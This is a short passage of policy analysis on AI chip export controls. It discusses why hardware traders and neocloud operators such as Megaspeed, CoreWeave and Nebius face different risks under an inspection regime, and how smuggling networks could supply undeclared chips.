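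Most of the people charged were traders who bought and resold hardware. Such a trader profits from the ban and may have little else to lose, whereas a neocloud has lenders, landlords and long contracts. Megaspeed had some of these ties, and its largest landlord dropped it as a tenant after the publicity, according to Stanciuc. CoreWeave or Nebius would lose far more if inspectors caught it hiding a data hall.

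Smuggling networks could undermine an inspection regime even if most operators accepted it. If some customers would pay extra for chips that no inspector had seen, traders who now supply buyers in China could sell to those customers too, using their existing contacts and warehouses. The risk would be greatest among small operators that buy second-hand chips, since they could end up with undeclared hardware without asking or knowing where it came from.
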